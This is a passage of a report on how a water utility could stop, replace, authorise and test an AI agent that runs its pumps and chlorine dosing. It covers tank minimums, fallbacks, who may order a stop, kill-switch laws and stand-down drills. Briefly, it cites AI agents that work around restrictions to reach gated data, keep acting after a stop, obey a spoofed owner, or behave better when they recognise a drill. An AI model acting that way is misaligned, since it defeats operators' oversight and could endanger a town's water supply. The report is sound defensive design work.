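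The station controllers should enforce the minimum instead. At 4,800 m³ they would start more pumps regardless of the timetable, and reject any command to stop them until the level recovered. The agent must not have permission to change this minimum. Each reservoir also needs its own minimum, because the total could be 60 per cent while one reservoir was empty and several were full.

The limit raises electricity costs because it leaves only 3,200 m³ for moving pumping to cheaper hours. A 30-minute takeover would leave 6,400 m³, so savings on electricity might offset some of the cost of automatic switching.

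### Controls, spare equipment and people

CISA and ASD's ACSC give the most relevant official advice on fallbacks. Their December 2025 guidance covers the return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies also ask operators to write down how to bypass or replace an AI system, and to add those steps to their existing safety and incident plans. Operators should also maintain a known good state, so that they can tell when to restore equipment from a backup. The guidance gives no numbers for staff or spare parts, so each operator has to work those out.

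If all 14 stations were the same size and the three with untested hand controls failed, the rest could deliver about 2,500 m³ an hour, enough for average demand but not for the peak. The crews also need a way to talk to one another if the office network is down.

A spare station controller is useful only if it already holds the current pump schedule and someone on shift can install it. The same applies to a spare dosing controller. Simple devices such as float switches need less preparation. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, call for analogue backups in infrastructure, though their concern is autonomous cyber weapons.

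**Staffing.** The 60-minute figure assumes that 14 people are available within an hour, but the night shift has only one. If only seven came, and each needed another 20 minutes to reach and switch a second station, takeover would take 110 minutes. The tanks would then need almost 5,900 m³ at peak. If a utility counts on its normal weekday staff, its shutdown path may not work on a public holiday.

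**Skill.** Automation leaves people to handle unusual situations while taking away the everyday work through which they would have learned how. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

Some skills fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still mostly read the instruments and handle the aircraft, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

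A small study of pilots suggests what water operators should practise, though it can't show how quickly they lose skills. The utility's staff will probably remember how to start a pump. They are more likely to have difficulty deciding which pumps to run for the next six hours, particularly the night operator. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that keeping people involved in decisions also keeps them trained for an emergency. In addition to any formal drills, operators could write the timetable themselves one day a week and compare it with the agent's.

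The utility could also keep the fixed schedule permanently if it turns out to cost only slightly more than the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) advises organisations to consider simpler solutions for repetitive tasks, which may be less risky than an agent.

### DeepMind's data-centre cooling

Engineers have already solved part of this problem for a different kind of AI. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a system that directly controlled the cooling in several Google data centres. An earlier version only made recommendations for human operators to carry out.

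Every five minutes, the AI system took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system discarded low-confidence actions and chose the best combination within its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen settings against the operators' limits before applying them. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, which returned the cooling to the conventional rules used before.

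DeepMind reported average energy savings of around 30 per cent. It had kept the system within a narrower range of settings than necessary, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety. The utility's minimum tank level is the same kind of compromise.

Later work applied the approach outside Google's own buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in live trials at two commercial sites. These figures come from the companies involved. They measure efficiency, so they are little help in judging how well a handover would work in an emergency.

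The cooling controller precedent supports two parts of the shutdown path: a check outside the AI system on the commands it issues, and a fallback that is always ready. It is less useful for dealing with credentials, sub-agents and commands already sent, because a cooling controller produces a limited set of settings and cannot delegate its work.

### Automatic and human triggers

People can fail to press a stop button even when the danger is obvious and anyone may press it. Perez describes a man caught at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. An operator who must interpret a falling reservoir level, and who might cause a shortage by acting, has more reasons to hesitate.

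An automatic trigger acts immediately, but it can stop a healthy agent. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators of AI systems to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, and the same comparison is useful for an alarm. Suppose the utility's agent gives 0.5 harmful commands a year, as in the earlier risk estimate, and the alarm detects nine out of ten of them but also sounds falsely once a month. It would give 0.45 true alarms and 12 false ones a year, so about 96 per cent of its alarms would be false.

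If every alarm stopped the agent, the utility would have nearly 27 needless stops for each necessary one. This would be worthwhile only if a needless stop did less than a twenty-seventh of the harm that the faster response prevented. A needless stop might cost a little extra electricity and an evening's overtime if the fallback is practised, but it could leave part of the town without water if the fallback is untested. Improving the fallback therefore also makes an automatic trigger safer.

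Redundant sensors help too. If the alarm sounds only when at least two of three separate level sensors read low, one faulty sensor can neither cause a stop nor prevent one. This also makes sabotage harder, because an intruder would have to fake two low readings instead of one to stop the agent.

The utility can automate only some of the ten steps. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes a UK NCSC framework for estimating the risk of defensive actions and automating the least risky ones, which often only advise a person. The NCSC's Dave Chismon warns that more research is needed on how to prove that an action is low-risk. The framework is for cyber defence, but the utility can divide a shutdown in the same way.

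At the first alarm, the utility could automatically call the crews and block new commands from the agent, while the stations continued with their loaded timetable. The operator would then have 15 minutes to decide whether to lift the block or complete the shutdown. The block would prevent the agent from doing further damage while the operator decides, and a false alarm would usually do little harm.

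A block could still do harm if a burst main set off the alarm and the agent was rerouting water around the break. The operator needs to see why the alarm sounded and be able to lift the block quickly. Either way, pumps should still start automatically when storage falls to its minimum level. The outlet should also close automatically if the chlorine dose is dangerous, because waiting 15 minutes could send badly dosed water to customers. The town can draw on storage while the outlet is closed.

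## Who may order a stop

The utility's shutdown path relies on the shift operator having the authority to order a stop, but many organisations have never decided who has that authority. The vendor, the model's developer and the state may also be able to stop the agent, sometimes without asking the utility.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez divides the power to stop a system into four parts:

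- *Technical affordances*: what someone can stop, at what point, how quickly and with what side effects.
- *Interruption authority*: who may stop it, under what conditions and against whose objection.
- *Epistemic triggers*: what evidence is enough to justify a stop.
- *Epistemic standing*: whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or dispute a stop.

All four questions have simple answers for an escalator, but in a refinery the person who notices a problem may not know how to shut the unit down safely. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

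An agent can separate these powers further. At the utility, a repair crew may be the first to hear that something is wrong with a pump but has no access to the agent. The operator can block the agent's commands, but of the three, only the vendor can disable the restart service. The vendor cannot see the reservoirs, and it earns money only while the agent runs.

Whoever receives a stop order also needs to know that it is genuine. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If the utility's agent accepted stop orders by message, an intruder could disrupt the water supply by sending one. The operator should instead log in to the switch in front of the station controllers and block the agent there.

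People with the authority to order a stop may not use it. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, according to a study Perez cites. The aviation industry has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore. The reservoir alarm serves the same purpose for the utility's night operator.

### What 1,400 incidents show

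Perez's study of AI incidents also shows which part is usually missing. It uses the May 2026 edition of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, which held 1,480 incidents. Perez developed the classification on 80 of them and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

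Excluding the 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental left 1,213. Of these, 972 (roughly 80 per cent) had no stop. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop.

Institutions stopped the system in 209 of the other 241 incidents. Companies withdrew products, agencies and courts issued orders, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 was one of these stops. Technical cut-offs inside the system accounted for the remaining 32.

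Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, no stop was available, because legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology was missing in 126.

The pattern was reversed for autonomous systems, where 30 of 35 cases lacked the technology. But those 30 included 15 vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents, so they provide little evidence about an agent like the utility's. The utility should make sure it has both the means and the authority to stop the agent.

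The figure of 80 per cent covers only reported incidents. It may not reflect how often people fail to stop dangerous AI in general, because a stop that prevents harm is less likely to make the news. The classification is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility.

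Two language models can also agree because they make the same mistake, just as agents built on similar models can fail together. Perez rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and changed five. Perez finalized the rules for resolving disagreements after previewing 200 incidents but before applying the rules to the full set.

The division between legal and technical gaps is the least certain result. Perez has no agreement figure for it, and it depends heavily on counting deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The finding that institutions do most of the stopping depends less on that choice.

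### Comparing the operator, the vendor and the state

Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt a running agent: the model, the connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors they run on, and the power supply. Different companies often control these places, and interrupting one may leave the others working.

The model only produces output, which the agent's program turns into action using its permissions. A block at the station controllers therefore works whatever the model produces.

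| Who holds the power | What they can stop | What they know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utility | The agent's access to pumps, dosing equipment and purchasing | Reservoir levels, current repairs and who is ready to take over | Cannot reach every copy on the vendor's cloud |
| The vendor | The agent's program, its sub-agents and the restart service | The agent's technical logs and faults at other customers | Cannot see the reservoirs and may lose income from a stop |
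| The model's developer | The model, for many customers at once | Misuse and faults across those customers | May not know which customers use it to run pumps |
| The state | Whatever the law lets it order others to stop | Reports from several companies and secret intelligence | Relies on companies to carry out the order and may not know who depends on the agent |

The utility should hold the main authority to order a stop because it alone knows whether the town has enough water for a handover. The vendor should be required to carry out its part of the stop at any hour. It also needs limited authority to stop the agent on its own, since a fault may first appear at another customer. Its contract can require it to phone the control room before cutting off the agent, unless waiting would cause more harm.

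### Losing the agent without choosing to stop it

The utility could also lose its agent over a dispute unrelated to water. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also supplied a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

Anthropic received a US export-control directive at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

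If the utility were in central Europe and its agent ran on Fable 5, the directive would have arrived at 11:21 pm local time, with one operator on duty. If access had ended at 11:30 pm, before the agent had loaded Saturday's pump times, the stations would have run out of instructions at midnight. A 90-minute takeover would have finished at 1 am. With no pumps running for that hour, storage would have fallen by 2,000 m³ at average demand. The 4,800 m³ minimum would have covered this, but half-empty tanks with no minimum would have left much less time for mistakes.

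The 19 days would have been harder to manage, because the utility has a seven-day limit on the fixed schedules and would have needed to review them twice before the model returned. It should have staff who can revise the schedules every week for as long as necessary.

Anthropic's other models remained available, and a vendor might have switched its customers to one automatically. At the utility, such a switch could put an untested model in charge of the pumps under the old model's credentials. The contract should require the utility's consent before the vendor makes one. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check which models their systems call and what those systems do when a model is unavailable.

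Anthropic obeyed the directive but disputed it. The company said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the government appeared to be worried about a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. Although Anthropic had a commercial interest in keeping the model available, its objection illustrates Perez's framework. Anthropic was technically able to stop the models, but the parties disagreed about what evidence was sufficient and whose judgement should prevail. Customers lost access before the parties had resolved this disagreement.

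### Laws already enacted

Seven of the 40 instruments in Perez's survey have binding stop provisions: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a running system. California's provision is one of the other four, and it ends a company's licence to use an AI system if the company has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content.

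The survey leaves out laws about activities that existed before AI. A safety regulator may already have power to close a dangerous plant, whether or not an AI runs it. The EU's Seveso Directive on major chemical accidents, for instance, requires member states to prohibit a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient. A utility should therefore check its sector's rules as well as AI laws.

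**European Union.** Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The system must halt "in a safe state", which the Act does not define. Article 26(5) requires a deployer, the organisation using the system, to suspend it if there is reason to think that it presents a risk. The Act does not specify who in that organisation gives the order or when the system may restart. No public authority may use the built-in stop.

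These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to critical infrastructure, where the Act's high-risk list covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water or electricity. The utility should prepare to comply because its agent doses chlorine, even though lawyers could argue about whether a pump scheduler is a safety component.

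The sensible way for the utility to meet the deployer's duty is to follow the whole shutdown path and record why any step had to be delayed.

Under Article 93(1)(c), the European Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A European utility could therefore lose its model through an order from either the Commission or the US government.

**South Korea.** Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister may only recommend that they build the shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a function that the company never installed. Perez also doubts that a power spread across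 so many agencies would work in an emergency. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the function.

In Vietnam, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident with technical measures to correct, suspend or recall the system, and must notify the authorities. Government agencies can also require a suspension. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility in any national law in the survey.

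**Montana.** The state's 2025 Right to Compute Act requires anyone who deploys AI to control infrastructure to write a risk management policy, but does not require them to be able to stop the system. Under *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), in the Montana Code Annotated, the policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the American standards institute NIST. The deployer does not have to write the policy until after deploying the system, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

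The Montana Legislature's original bill was much closer to what a utility needs. It would have required deployers to be able to disable the AI system's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause, and to test a policy that included a fallback. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed the shutdown requirement by amendment. Operators in Montana could still adopt the deleted text as an internal rule.

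### American proposals

No American AI-specific law in Perez's survey gives a public authority the power to halt a running system. Laws in California and New York require developers to report certain serious incidents. Several members of Congress have proposed bills that go further, but none had become law by early October 2026.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down an AI system. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the act would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, are offered to outside users, and earn the company at least $500 million a year. Triggers would include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

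The order would have to be proportionate. The secretary could start by limiting access or disabling one capability, and the company would have to preserve the model and its records. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

The utility is too small to be a covered company, but the developer of its agent's model might be one. If it is, the utility could lose its agent because of an order addressed to someone else, as happened in June.

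The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on 9 September, would direct NIST to develop standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents on an organisation's network. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, one of the bill's sponsors mentions agents already present on utility systems. The bill would help a utility find its agents, but standards for cutting off an agent's access would not by themselves keep the utility's pumps running.

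The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power targets developers and would give a utility no procedure for a handover.

California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and every version under their control, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that takes the downsides of stopping into account.

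### The dispute over a state kill switch

The case for letting the state order a stop is strongest when no operator can deal with the danger alone. In July 2026, Hugging Face could defend its own servers but could not switch off the agents OpenAI was running. If ten utilities used agents with the same flaw, each might see only its own shortage. A public authority with reports from all ten could recognise the pattern and order the developer to act. It could also act when a company was reluctant to stop a profitable product.

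Opponents doubt that such an order would work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, told Reason it was "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill to solve cyber intrusions immediately. Perez supports a state power but points out that stopping a model does not cancel the instructions an agent has already issued. The bill also does not cover the servers that run the agent's program, and an order to the developer would not reach a copy of the model running on a utility's own computers.

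Perez would require a means of stopping at several of the six places and add an emergency power over the infrastructure that agents run on. That would help against agents attacking other companies' computers, since even a partial stop could limit the damage. At a utility, the order of the steps matters as much as the number of places where someone can intervene.

A broad order could also harm services that depend on the model. The Kill Switch Act could require developers to move those services to a backup system or an earlier version. This would only partly help, because an earlier model may never have scheduled that utility's pumps. American workplace law offers a better precedent. When a court halts a dangerous operation, it must allow people to stop the work "in a safe and orderly manner". An AI law could similarly give infrastructure operators time to reach a safe state (at least 90 minutes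 for this utility) before the developer cuts them off, unless the agent itself is the immediate danger.

Thierer also expects officials to misuse the power, and warns that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. The June directive makes the fear of misuse more credible, since Anthropic received no detailed explanation. But the government issued that directive without a kill-switch law, so rejecting the bill would not prevent similar orders. A law could require evidence, a proportionate response and prompt review. None of the safety frameworks that Perez examined from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provides for halting a model already in use, so even a modest legal minimum would add something.

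A limited state power to order a stop seems justified for dangers that affect more than one company. It would be a poor substitute for the operator's own authority, because officials would rarely know the current operating conditions, such as how much water is in a utility's tanks.

### Who may stop the utility's agent

The utility should let one person stop the agent but require two to restart it. A needless stop does little harm once staff have practised the fallback, while a mistaken restart could put a faulty agent back in control of the pumps. The manager responsible for the agent's cost savings should not be able to veto a stop.

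The staff also need instructions for nights and for failed communications. This allocation would fit on one page in the control room:

| Situation | Who decides | What they do | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reservoir alarm sounds, day or night | A fixed rule, then the shift operator | The rule blocks new commands from the agent and calls the crews. The operator has 15 minutes to lift the block or complete the shutdown | If the operator does not answer, the on-call crew leader completes the shutdown |
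| Someone at a station sees danger | Any employee or contractor may recommend a stop; a trained crew may act at its own station | The crew switches the station to local control, then calls the operator | If the crew cannot reach the operator, it stays and watches the pumps |
| Badly dosed water is about to leave the works | An automatic rule, the shift operator or the duty chemist | Close the outlet and supply the town from storage | Staff at the works close the outlet by hand |
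| The vendor finds a serious fault | The shift operator, on the vendor's advice | Move the stations to fixed schedules, then tell the vendor to stop the agent | If nobody answers within 15 minutes, or waiting would cause more harm, the vendor blocks new commands but leaves the loaded pump times alone |
| A government order arrives | The operations manager, or the shift operator at night | Check the order through a known phone number, start the fallback and stop the agent by the deadline | If the developer has already withdrawn the model, follow the next row |
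| The agent or the vendor's cloud goes silent | The shift operator | Block the agent's commands so that a returning copy cannot use an old plan, and start fixed schedules before the loaded times run out | The on-call crew leader takes over |
| The control room loses contact with a station | Nobody needs to give an order | The controller follows its stored schedule and level switches, and a crew goes to check | The crew runs the pumps by hand |
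| Phones and the office network both fail | Each crew leader | Go to the assigned station, switch it to local control and report by radio | Keep to the written schedule until someone makes contact |
| Someone wants to restart the agent after a shutdown | The operations manager and an independent engineer, together | Check the written restart conditions and restart only in office hours | Keep the fallback running |

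## Testing the path and deciding whether the agent may run

The utility now has a shutdown path and a page of instructions for using it, but it can't rely on the path until it has tested it. A badly run drill could itself cause a water shortage. The utility can keep that risk low by starting with tests that can't affect the supply and moving on to riskier ones only when those succeed.

### Five tests, in order of risk

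In a table-top exercise, the people who would carry out a shutdown talk through an invented emergency. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) describes one that the US Army held in April with executives from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies. They worked through an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific to see how AI agents could help fend off cyberattacks. The utility needs only an afternoon, its own staff and someone from the vendor. The organiser might announce that it is two in the morning, the reservoirs are falling and nobody at the vendor is answering the phone, then ask each person what they would do. These exercises are good at exposing out-of-date phone numbers and cases where two people each expect the other to act. They reveal little about how long a shutdown would take, since nobody has to drive to a pumping station.

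Engineers next connect a copy of the agent to simulated stations. They can run a year of recorded demand through a computer model of the pipes and reservoirs to see whether the fixed schedules would have kept enough water in the tanks. They can also test conditions that would be too dangerous to create on the live system. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence, suggests four cases: an unreliable input, a failed outside service, an instruction that conflicts with a limit on authority, and an operator who withdraws permission halfway through a task. An agent that finishes its task only by exceeding its permissions should fail the test.

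The engineers might use a second AI system to look for ways round the controls. The American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published advice on this in October 2026, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want organisations to use AI for such attacks only where its out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. The simulation should therefore have no connection to the real stations. The simulation's main weakness is that it contains only what the engineers built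 into it. If they leave out the vendor's restart service, the copy of the agent will stay off when the real agent would have restarted.

A hardware test uses real equipment that isn't needed to supply the town during the test. Engineers can put a spare station controller on a bench, set it to block the agent's commands, and send it hundreds of them. The controller should reject every command, follow its stored schedule, and still signal a pump to start when the level switch trips. The engineers should also visit the three stations with untested hand controls and run each pump by hand while the other stations supply the town.

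In a partial live takeover, crews switch one station to local control, and later four or five, on a mild day with full tanks. This gives the utility its first real data on the crews' travel times. But the agent still schedules the remaining stations and may make up for the crews' mistakes by pumping more elsewhere, so a steady reservoir level is weak evidence that the crews did well. Engineers should compare each station's flow with its own schedule.

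A full live takeover moves all 14 stations to the fixed schedules. The pumps can keep running because each station can follow its loaded schedule until a crew arrives. The first takeover should be in office hours, at average demand and with full tanks. One person needs the authority to end it, for example if storage falls to the 4,800 m³ minimum. Later drills should last the full seven days, because a schedule that works on a weekday may not suit the weekend.

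Some drills must also take place at inconvenient times. GovInsider's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach means for governments* argues that an organisation's own staff must be able to revoke access at three in the morning on a public holiday. If nobody has used the stop since acceptance testing, the owner has only the vendor's assurance that it works.

### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security Newswire proposes a *stand-down drill*, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to every system and is no longer doing anything. The organisation should run the drill with agents working as a team, and give them no access to its systems until it is sure they will obey.

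The two checks need different evidence. To check access, the utility's engineers could try every credential in the authority inventory with a harmless command, such as a request to change a setting on a spare controller. Every attempt should fail, including attempts from sessions that were already open when the stop began. Checking for activity takes longer, because a job scheduled for midnight may show no activity at noon. The engineers would need to watch network traffic, calls to the model and messages to the chemical supplier for at least a day. Before the stop, they could also plant a marked job that is scheduled to write a line to a test file an hour after the stop. If the line appears, the stop missed at least that job.

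For the team test, they should give the order while the scheduling agent, its sub-agents and the maintenance agent are halfway through a shared job, such as rearranging the pumping around a repair. Otherwise they won't find out whether one agent would finish the job for the others.

The evidence has to come from records the agents can't alter. An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical logistics system whose main screen confirms a stop while a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through another service. The article treats missing or unreliable evidence as a separate result, with control left "unverified". If the vendor has no logs for the hour after the stop, the utility should record the drill as unverified and repeat it.

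The weakest part of the stand-down proposal is its reliance on obedience. An agent may recognise a drill and behave better than usual. Homeland Security Newswire itself points out that telling an agent to stop is of little use if the agent can keep using its tools. A harder test would replace the agent with a simple program that ignores the order and keeps sending commands with the agent's credentials. If those commands are blocked, the block doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. A capable agent might still look for another route. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the American agencies want organisations to design controls that assume agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. People should therefore search for such routes as well.

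A stand-down drill also doesn't establish that the water supply will continue. The agent could stop as intended while the reservoirs drained, so the utility should record separately whether the agent stopped and whether the water supply continued.

Ending a drill also needs care, because a technician who silenced the reservoir alarm for it could easily forget to turn the alarm back on. The Vanguard USA reports that the American agencies want staff to confirm that monitors, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms are working before any agent resumes.

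### What a run of clean drills supports

Suppose the path fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and each drill is independent of the others. The chance of *n* drills without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with such a run, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce it only 5 per cent of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It is slightly too high for small numbers, so the table uses the exact formula.

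| Clean, independent drills | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL). For a function needed no more than once a year, SIL 1 means that it fails between one in ten and one in a hundred times it is needed, and SIL 2 means between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. Thirty clean drills therefore only just support the failure rate for SIL 1, and 300 only just support the rate for SIL 2. The standard also sets requirements for designing, building and maintaining the function, so the utility can't earn a level through drills alone.

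At one full takeover drill a month, 30 drills would take two and a half years and 300 would take 25 years. If the agent gives 0.5 harmful commands a year and the utility tolerates one harmful event in 1,000 years, a utility relying on takeover alone could let it fail only once in 500 attempts. Supporting that rate would take about 1,500 drills without a failure, or 125 years of monthly drills. It is far quicker to add independent protection layers, such as limits in the station controllers, which engineers can test hundreds of times on a bench.

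### Why some drills count for less

The calculation assumes that the drills are independent and resemble a real emergency. Thirty shutdowns that all start with the same broken network cable are closer to one test than to 30. The utility should vary the cause, time of day, demand and people involved, and should include attacks. National Law Review explains that the American agencies' definition of a "control incident" excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. A drill programme based only on that definition would leave out the contractor's report with a hidden command.

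Even varied drills can hide a weak spot. If the utility ran 25 of the 30 drills by day and five at night, when only one operator is on duty, and none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5 per cent overall but 45 per cent at night.

Announced drills mostly test people who are already prepared. Crews who know the date may wait near their stations, which removes much of the 60 minutes the utility allows for travel. Staff need warning of the first few live drills for safety, but those drills shouldn't count as evidence of how quickly staff could take over in an emergency.

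Results from an old model version may no longer apply to the agent that is running. If the vendor updates the model every six months, monthly drills give at most six clean results per version, which supports an upper bound of 39 per cent on the failure rate. Results for parts that don't depend on the agent's behaviour carry over, which is another reason to build the path from such parts.

The utility also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Eurasia Review warns that an average response time can hide occasional delays beyond a critical deadline. If nine takeovers take 65 minutes each and one takes 130, the average is about 72 minutes, which is within the 90-minute limit. But in the slowest case, the town could have run out of water 40 minutes before the crews finished. That drill counts as a failure even if the tanks were full that day.

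A failed drill must stay in the record. One failure in 30 raises the upper bound from 9.5 to about 15 per cent, and the utility would need 46 drills in total, with no further failures, to get it back below 10. Engineers can reasonably start a new count for the failed step if they redesign it, but not if they merely repeat the drill until it succeeds.

At least one drill should test what happens when nobody responds. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Similarly, the utility's on-call crew leader completes the shutdown if the operator doesn't answer within 15 minutes. Testing this would require the operator to ignore the alarm on purpose.

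### A safety case for the utility

Someone has to decide whether the agent may run, using the inventories, hazard analysis, estimates and drill results. Several industries usually combine such material in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a specific use and place. British offshore oil platforms need one before they may operate.

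A safety case starts with a claim, which should be narrow enough to disprove. "The agent is safe" is too vague. The utility might claim that the agent, on its current model version, may schedule pumps at all 14 stations for the next six months, because staff can replace it with the fixed schedules before customers lose water. The argument divides this into smaller claims, each of which needs its own evidence and a list of *defeaters*, facts that would make it fail.

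| Part of the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff learn of trouble in time | Tests of the reservoir alarm, whose sensors don't depend on the agent | The agent can filter or delay the alarm |
| A block stops every command from the agent | Bench tests with a program that ignores stop orders | The agent can log in to the engineers' workstation, whose commands the block lets through |
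| Nothing restarts the agent or carries on its work | Team stand-down drills, with at least a day of independent records | Someone finds a copy or job that is missing from the inventory |
| Crews take over within 90 minutes | Every takeover time, including those at night | One takeover exceeds 90 minutes, or too few trained people are on call |
| The tanks hold enough water for those 90 minutes | Records showing that storage stayed above 4,800 m³ | Peak demand rises above 3,200 m³ an hour, as in a heatwave |
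| The fixed schedules can supply the town for seven days | The simulation, then a week-long live drill | A new housing estate or a failed pump makes the schedules out of date |

The case relies as little as possible on the agent behaving well, because good evidence of that is hard to get. Eurasia Review cites Anthropic's 9 October 2026 disclosure that its Claude models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach gated data. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact, but several of the cases occurred in regular use rather than in tests.

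A safety case can also become paperwork that supports a decision someone has already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that those responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the fleet had flown for 30 years. A manager at the utility could make the same mistake by pointing to the agent's uneventful first year, which is little evidence that the stop works if nobody used it. Someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's savings should therefore look for defeaters. The American agencies similarly recommend independent external auditors.

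### Four possible decisions

The utility can let the agent run with the authority requested, let it run with narrower authority, let it only advise, or refuse it. Drill results help the utility choose. If the stand-down drill fails, the agent shouldn't hold any credential that can change the plant, however good the fallback is. If the agent stops reliably but crews can't take over in time, the utility can limit the agent to the number of stations the crews can handle.

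In advise-only mode, the agent proposes a timetable and an operator enters it. This largely removes the problem of stopping the agent, but the utility may still depend on the agent. Operators who accept every proposal could lose their skills just as they would under full automation. The utility should therefore record how often operators change a proposal and have them regularly practise writing the timetable themselves.

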